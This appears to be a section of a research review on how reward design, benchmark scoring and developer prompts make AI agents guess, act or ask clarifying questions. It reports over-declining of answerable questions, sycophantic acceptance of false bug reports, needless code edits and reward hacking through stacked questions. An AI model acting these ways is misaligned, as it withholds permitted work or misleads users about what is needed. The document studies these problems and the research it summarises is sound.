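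Scoring responses with a checklist instead of preferences can still reward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Mahmoud and others in which 90.2% of a checklist's weight was on things a response should contain. Longer responses met more of these criteria but did no better on the criteria about what to leave out, and training on the checklist made responses longer. A checklist for a market report might reward sections on competitors, prices and risks, but not reward the writer for noticing that the client didn't need a report.

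This is probably the closest parallel in training to the documents in the AI Village. But these studies measured the length of single responses, not how many documents or emails an agent produces over several days, so the connection is an inference.

### Why a test can make guessing pay

On tasks with a correct answer, the scoring rule itself can favour output. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. If *p* is the chance that the student's best guess is right, the expected scores are:

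- **Guessing:** *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
- **Leaving a blank:** 0

Guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero, so even a student who is 1% sure should write something. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *k* points. Guessing then has an expected score of

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the examiner should therefore set the penalty at

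*k* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) An agent that is 60% sure of reading A should guess if the penalty is 1, because its expected score is 0.2. If the penalty is 3, its expected score is −0.6, so it should leave a blank.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a program either passes the tests or fails. They propose stating in each question the confidence threshold above which a guess is worth the risk.

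A clarifying question also scores zero if the test ends before anyone can answer it. But their analysis leaves out requests whose meaning depends on something only the user knows, so it supports the output hypothesis only by analogy.

The calculation proves that the scoring rule rewards guessing, but not that models guess because of it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides some experimental evidence by changing the rule. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which had rarely admitted uncertainty, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. The model then declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in a factual set and 27.5% in a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on the first set and from 49.4% to 60.9% on the second. The overall share of correct answers fell by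 less than 15%.

The highest-scoring strategy under this rule is never to answer, because admitting uncertainty always earns 1. Yet the trained model answered nearly half of the first set and most of the second. Training made it admit uncertainty more often, but left it far from never answering. Calculating the best strategy for a score can therefore overestimate how much training on that score will change a model.

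Training can also make a model decline too often. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained without a penalty for declining answerable questions declined far too many of them, and its accuracy dropped sharply. Adding the penalty restored much of the accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

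### Coding tasks that always need a change

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* that needless edits likely come from reinforcement learning on coding tasks that nearly all require a change. If every bug report in training describes a real bug, checking whether the bug exists never changes what the agent should do. Reproducing the bug can still help the agent fix it, but an agent that can guess the fix from the report loses nothing by skipping this step.

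Adding some reports of bugs that are already fixed might not be enough, because the usual tests would pass whether the agent left the program alone or made a harmless but useless edit. To discourage such edits, the scoring would have to compare the code before and after the run.

Gloaguen and colleagues did not train a model to test their suggestion, and it is hard to reconcile with the agents' failure to edit most of the incorrectly fixed programs. Preference training is another possible cause of the needless edits. The researchers compare these edits to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that human raters systematically reward sycophantic responses. An agent that has learned to agree with users may accept a bug report's claim that there is a bug.

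Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, adding some already-fixed bugs to one copy's training, and scoring both for unnecessary changes. If the copy trained only on real bugs made more unnecessary changes, the mix of tasks would be at least part of the cause. The nearest existing evidence is that reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B more likely to repeat an action after researchers had changed the task. However, that experiment used household and shopping tasks and didn't vary how many of them required action.

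### What developers tell agents to do

Developers also ask for persistence directly. According to a copy published by Tabbit, OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra offers instructions telling the model to "bias towards action" and "persist until the user's intended goal is complete". The model should complete any work the context already authorises before asking a clarifying question. The instructions make an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible actions.

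This can be sensible for a coding agent, because one that asks too early may leave the user waiting for work it could already have done, and code is usually easy to restore. A sent email is hard to take back, but an agent may not consider a thank-you note to a stranger "clearly" irreversible, so the exception might not have prevented the kindness emails.

The instructions are also some evidence that GPT-6 Astra doesn't have a strong built-in preference for action. OpenAI presumably offers them because the model sometimes stops or asks too soon without them.

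Other guidance leaves more of the choice to whoever writes the prompt. OpenAI advises developers who build coding agents on GPT-5.5 to be explicit about "when to continue versus ask for help". Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model find an efficient way to reach it. The guide also recommends retrieval budgets, which limit how much an agent searches, and validation rules, which require it to check its work. The same prompt can therefore discourage one kind of information gathering and require another.

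Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes its author's experience with Claude Code. When Claude runs into something the instructions didn't cover, it has to decide based on "its best guess of what I want", and longer jobs contain more such gaps. On this account, Claude normally guesses when it meets a gap, so the user has to find the important gaps.

The effect of instructions is easier to establish than that of training, because researchers can change a prompt without changing the model, as they did in FixedBench. The instructions there clearly contributed to the needless edits, but they weren't the only cause.

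Newer models may depend less on detailed instructions. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. If agents persist just as much without those instructions, training is the likely source of the habit. However, an evaluation that scores only finished code wouldn't show whether Claude had started asking fewer questions or making more needless changes.

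### Rewarding what a question leads to

If single-turn rewards discourage questions, rewarding later outcomes should encourage them. Wu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. For each possible reply, they continued the conversation for a few turns with a second model simulating the user. The reply's reward depended on the quality of the final product, the amount of text exchanged and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions, and the version trained on later outcomes.

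| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the intended text, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The prompt alone produced more than half of the improvement in documents but less than a third in mathematics. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with one of the three assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner than those who used the original. The prompted model was slower than the trained one, partly because it often asked unnecessary questions.

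Training also had a drawback. Wu and colleagues tested the model on a different set of questions, some ambiguous and some clear, that it had not been trained on.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |

The trained model asked nearly three times as many needless clarifying questions as the original, but it also became better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones. Its score on *d′*, a measure of this ability from signal detection theory, rose from about 0.32 to 0.66. GPT-4o scored about 0.69 although it seldom asked anything, so it could distinguish ambiguous questions about as well as the trained model but needed much stronger evidence before it asked. A model that asks few questions may therefore still be able to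 recognise ambiguity.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the information it obtained by asking questions in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed between 1 and 15 details from descriptions of photographs and had Qwen3-8B question a simulated user who knew the full description. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final description. With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guessing.

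The benefit also appeared with human participants. In 456 rounds, 76 participants described a picture and then answered an assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The questions and answers also brought the description closer to the reference text, by about twice as much. But each question was about 21 words longer, and each answer about 17 words longer. Participants may have stopped sooner because they had said what mattered or because the longer questions were tiring.

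The models had been trained to ask a set number of questions. When Pranav M R and colleagues let the models decide when to stop, they asked too few, and the share of missing details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Rewarding a model for asking good questions doesn't automatically teach it when to stop, which seems to be a separate skill.

### When rewards for questions go wrong

Rewarding questions directly could simply replace one countable product with another. *When and What to Ask* (2026) tries to prevent this by scoring each turn according to what it asks about:

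| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before it has the missing information | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list of missing items | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing items | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | 1.0 |

This rule deducts points for useless questions, so the model can't score well just by asking a lot. But a single turn earns the most reward when its message covers everything at once, which may produce long lists of questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead penalises "stacked multi-part questions" in clinical counselling, because they overwhelm the person answering. The researchers added this penalty partway through training against a preference reward model, which suggests that preference rewards had been encouraging such questions. If so, these rewards don't always favour answers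 over questions, and raters may expect a counsellor to ask questions.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each clarifying question for how well it brings out the missing fact and adds a separate bonus that governs when to ask. The model stayed as accurate on ordinary questions and did not start asking for clarification too often.

A model can stop asking questions even when the reward favours asking. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which object a person meant, sometimes by asking two or three questions. In one reinforcement-learning run, it stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more. In other runs with the same method, the model kept asking, so chance during training can produce different habits from the same reward.

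A model trained with a second reinforcement-learning method asked the right number of questions in 64.7% of the cases that needed two and 34.2% of those that needed three or more. A model trained only to imitate demonstrations did so in 89.1% and 66.7%. Here, models learned to gather information more reliably from imitation than from rewards, although in other experiments models learned from demonstrations to ignore their tasks.

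Training can also reduce questions when a model asks too many. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a model that relied on a prompt asked too many clarifying questions. After training with explicit penalties for its actions, it answered directly more often but still asked more when a query was ambiguous. Developers can therefore make a model ask more or fewer questions by changing the penalty for asking.

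Some recent models already ask too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on the value of understanding the user correctly, minus a penalty for each exchange. K2-Think V2 usually worked out what the user meant, but asked so many questions that its total score was strongly negative. The older GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before replying, came close to the best possible score. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer.
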